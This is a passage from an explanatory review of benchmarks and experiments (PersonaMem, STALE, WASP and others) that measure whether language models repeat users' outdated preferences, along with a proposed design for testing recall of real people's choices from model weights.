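Many of the outdated facts were true in the real world, and the updates were invented. For example, the prompt first named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models' weights probably contain the real author, which may have made the models more likely to repeat the old statement. Recall from the weights was not enough to cause errors by itself, because both models answered every question correctly when the old statement was absent from the prompt. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names to separate recall from the weights and recall from the prompt. They developed their instructions on the same 74 questions, which may have helped the models reach 100%, but the instructions were identical in both versions.

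### What other tests can separate

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents PersonaMem, a benchmark that also includes outdated preferences among its wrong answers. It has about 6,000 questions about 20 simulated users, whose preferences change over their conversations. For example, a fan of Italian food says they now prefer Mediterranean cooking. Each question has four possible replies, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant information. The results don't show how many errors were of each kind.

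The benchmark's main strength is its seven types of question, which separate remembering a change from acting on it. The 15 models averaged 62% when the right reply described how a preference had developed, and 43% when it had to acknowledge the latest preference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through all the changes makes the task easier. But the replies also differ between question types, so some wrong answers may just be easier to rule out.

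Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9% on the questions about the latest preference, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It must have strongly favoured certain wrong replies, quite possibly the outdated ones, but accuracy alone can't confirm that. The same model came last of 15 overall on PersonaMem and second of 25 on *HorizonBench*, so a model's result on one such test may be a poor predictor of its result on another.

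The later *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to *HorizonBench* because users mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, for example in an email they want the assistant to improve. Leading models got 37% to 48% of its questions right and did worse on preferences that had changed, but these results can't show whether the models' errors were outdated answers.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice when a later remark makes an earlier one out of date. In one of their examples, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. They wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three questions about each:

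- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A misleading question assumes that the user still cycles every day and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan.
- A practical question asks for a commuting plan without mentioning the bicycle or the injury.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 80.5% on the direct questions, 22% on the misleading ones and 63% on the practical ones. GPT-5.4 scored 22%, 2% and 23%. A model can therefore often identify information as outdated when asked directly and still fail to use that knowledge. But the misleading questions are poor evidence of recall because they contain the outdated information themselves. A model that writes the maintenance plan may be accepting the question's premise without having looked at the old conversation.

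Every scenario contains a change, so the right answer to the direct question is always that the old information no longer holds. A model that distrusted everything it had learned about a user would do well on it. The memory system that Chao and colleagues built scored about 90% on the direct questions but below 45% on the practical ones. It may be good at detecting changes or too quick to discard information, and only a test with unchanged cases could show which.

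Some scenarios also require a large inference from weak evidence. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The model is expected to infer that the user has moved, although it might be reasonable, and more cautious, to infer that the user is on holiday.

### Reversed, confirmed and unmentioned film preferences

An experiment in Xie and colleagues' work on WASP separates these possibilities better. It used real film titles from MovieLens but simulated users. Each user likes or dislikes each of four genres (horror, comedy, romance and science fiction), and an initial set of ratings covers two films per genre to show these preferences. A second set reverses the user's opinion of some genres, confirms others and leaves the rest out. The model then has to predict whether the user would like films that appear in neither set.

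Most of the methods in the comparison store the user's ratings in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the language model. The table gives accuracy after the second set of ratings; guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Confirmed genres | Reversed genres | Unmentioned genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| All ratings in the prompt | 59.9% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
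| Adapter trained on all the user's ratings | 78.3% | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| WASP without updates | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| WASP with updates | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The results for WASP without updates are almost exactly what a system that used only the first set of ratings should produce. With two possible answers, its 99% error rate on reversed genres means it gave the outdated answer nearly every time. The model with the ratings in its prompt also gave many outdated answers, but it was close to guessing on all three kinds of genre, so it shows little sign of reliance on the old ratings. Without the confirmed and unmentioned genres, a tester might have taken its 50% on reversed genres as evidence of that reliance.

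WASP without updates could not have been recalling ratings of the test films, because those films were new to it. It had learned general preferences, such as a dislike of horror, and applied them correctly to unfamiliar films, but the user's preferences had since changed. A model can therefore generalise well from one film to another and still give an outdated answer. Counting outdated answers measures whether a model updates what it has learned about a person, not whether it has memorised particular choices.

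Xie and colleagues trained WASP with updates on 96,000 examples of this exact kind of change, with clear ratings and no unrelated conversation. Its perfect scores show that it learned to let new ratings override old ones, but not whether it could infer a changed preference from a broken leg or a new job.

### What a test of recall from the weights would need

*HorizonBench*, PersonaMem and the scenarios of Chao and colleagues use simulated users, whom the models learn about only from conversations in the prompt. A model that chooses Mei Ling Chen's old preference is repeating something it has just read, so the result does not show whether models store real people's choices during training or repeat them years later, the kind of recall Saha and Choudhury want to prevent. Now that *HorizonBench* is public, future models could memorise its histories and answers, and it would then no longer test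 recall from the prompt alone.

An equivalent test for the weights would need three things. The first is known training records, to show which people's old choices the model was trained on, how often they appeared, and that their later choices were left out. The second is later answers from the same people, preferably with repeated questions both before and after the change to limit response noise. The third is a comparison model that was never trained on those people's records but is otherwise as similar as possible.

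The comparison model matters because a model can give someone's old answer without having any record of them. Suppose 200 people in a survey have changed their preference. The model trained on their old answers gives the old answer for 84 of them. The comparison model, which was not trained on those answers, gives the old answer for 60, because those answers are common among people of their age and country. Only the difference of 24 people, or 12 percentage points, is evidence that the records had an effect.

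A fair way to do this would be to split the people at random into two halves and train one copy of a model on each half's old records. Each person's record would then be in the training data of only one copy. Singh used pairs of models in a similar way to measure the effect of leaked programming facts. The prompt would have to identify the person well enough for the model to retrieve the stored record, for example by a user number or a few other known choices, without mentioning the old answer being tested.

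The tester should also compare the two models on people whose preferences stayed the same. If training on the records raises accuracy for these people but increases outdated answers for those who changed, the model is probably repeating the preferences it memorised. If accuracy rises in both groups, the model may be using the old records to predict how people change, for example from psychological thrillers to crime dramas.

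WASP's film experiment comes closest. It stored the records in extra weights, the tester knew exactly what the records contained, and the unmodified model served as a comparison. But the changes of preference were artificial, and a purpose-built network turned the ratings into weights. The separately trained adapters are more like ordinary training. They were trained on two old ratings and two new ones for each reversed genre and were right about half the time, so a model trained on both a person's earlier and later choices may not reliably favour either.

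The main practical difficulty is scale. A tester can afford to add the records in a short extra round of training, but this would probably exaggerate recall, as the deliberate leak of film ratings may have done. A developer that publishes its training data and saved copies of its model could instead compare copies from before and after the records appeared, using people whose records never appeared to allow for the model's general improvement. Recall might then be too rare to detect in a small survey. In a study by He and colleagues, models could name the last film for at most 0.22% of MovieLens users. At that rate, a tester with 200 people who had changed their minds would expect to find less than one case.
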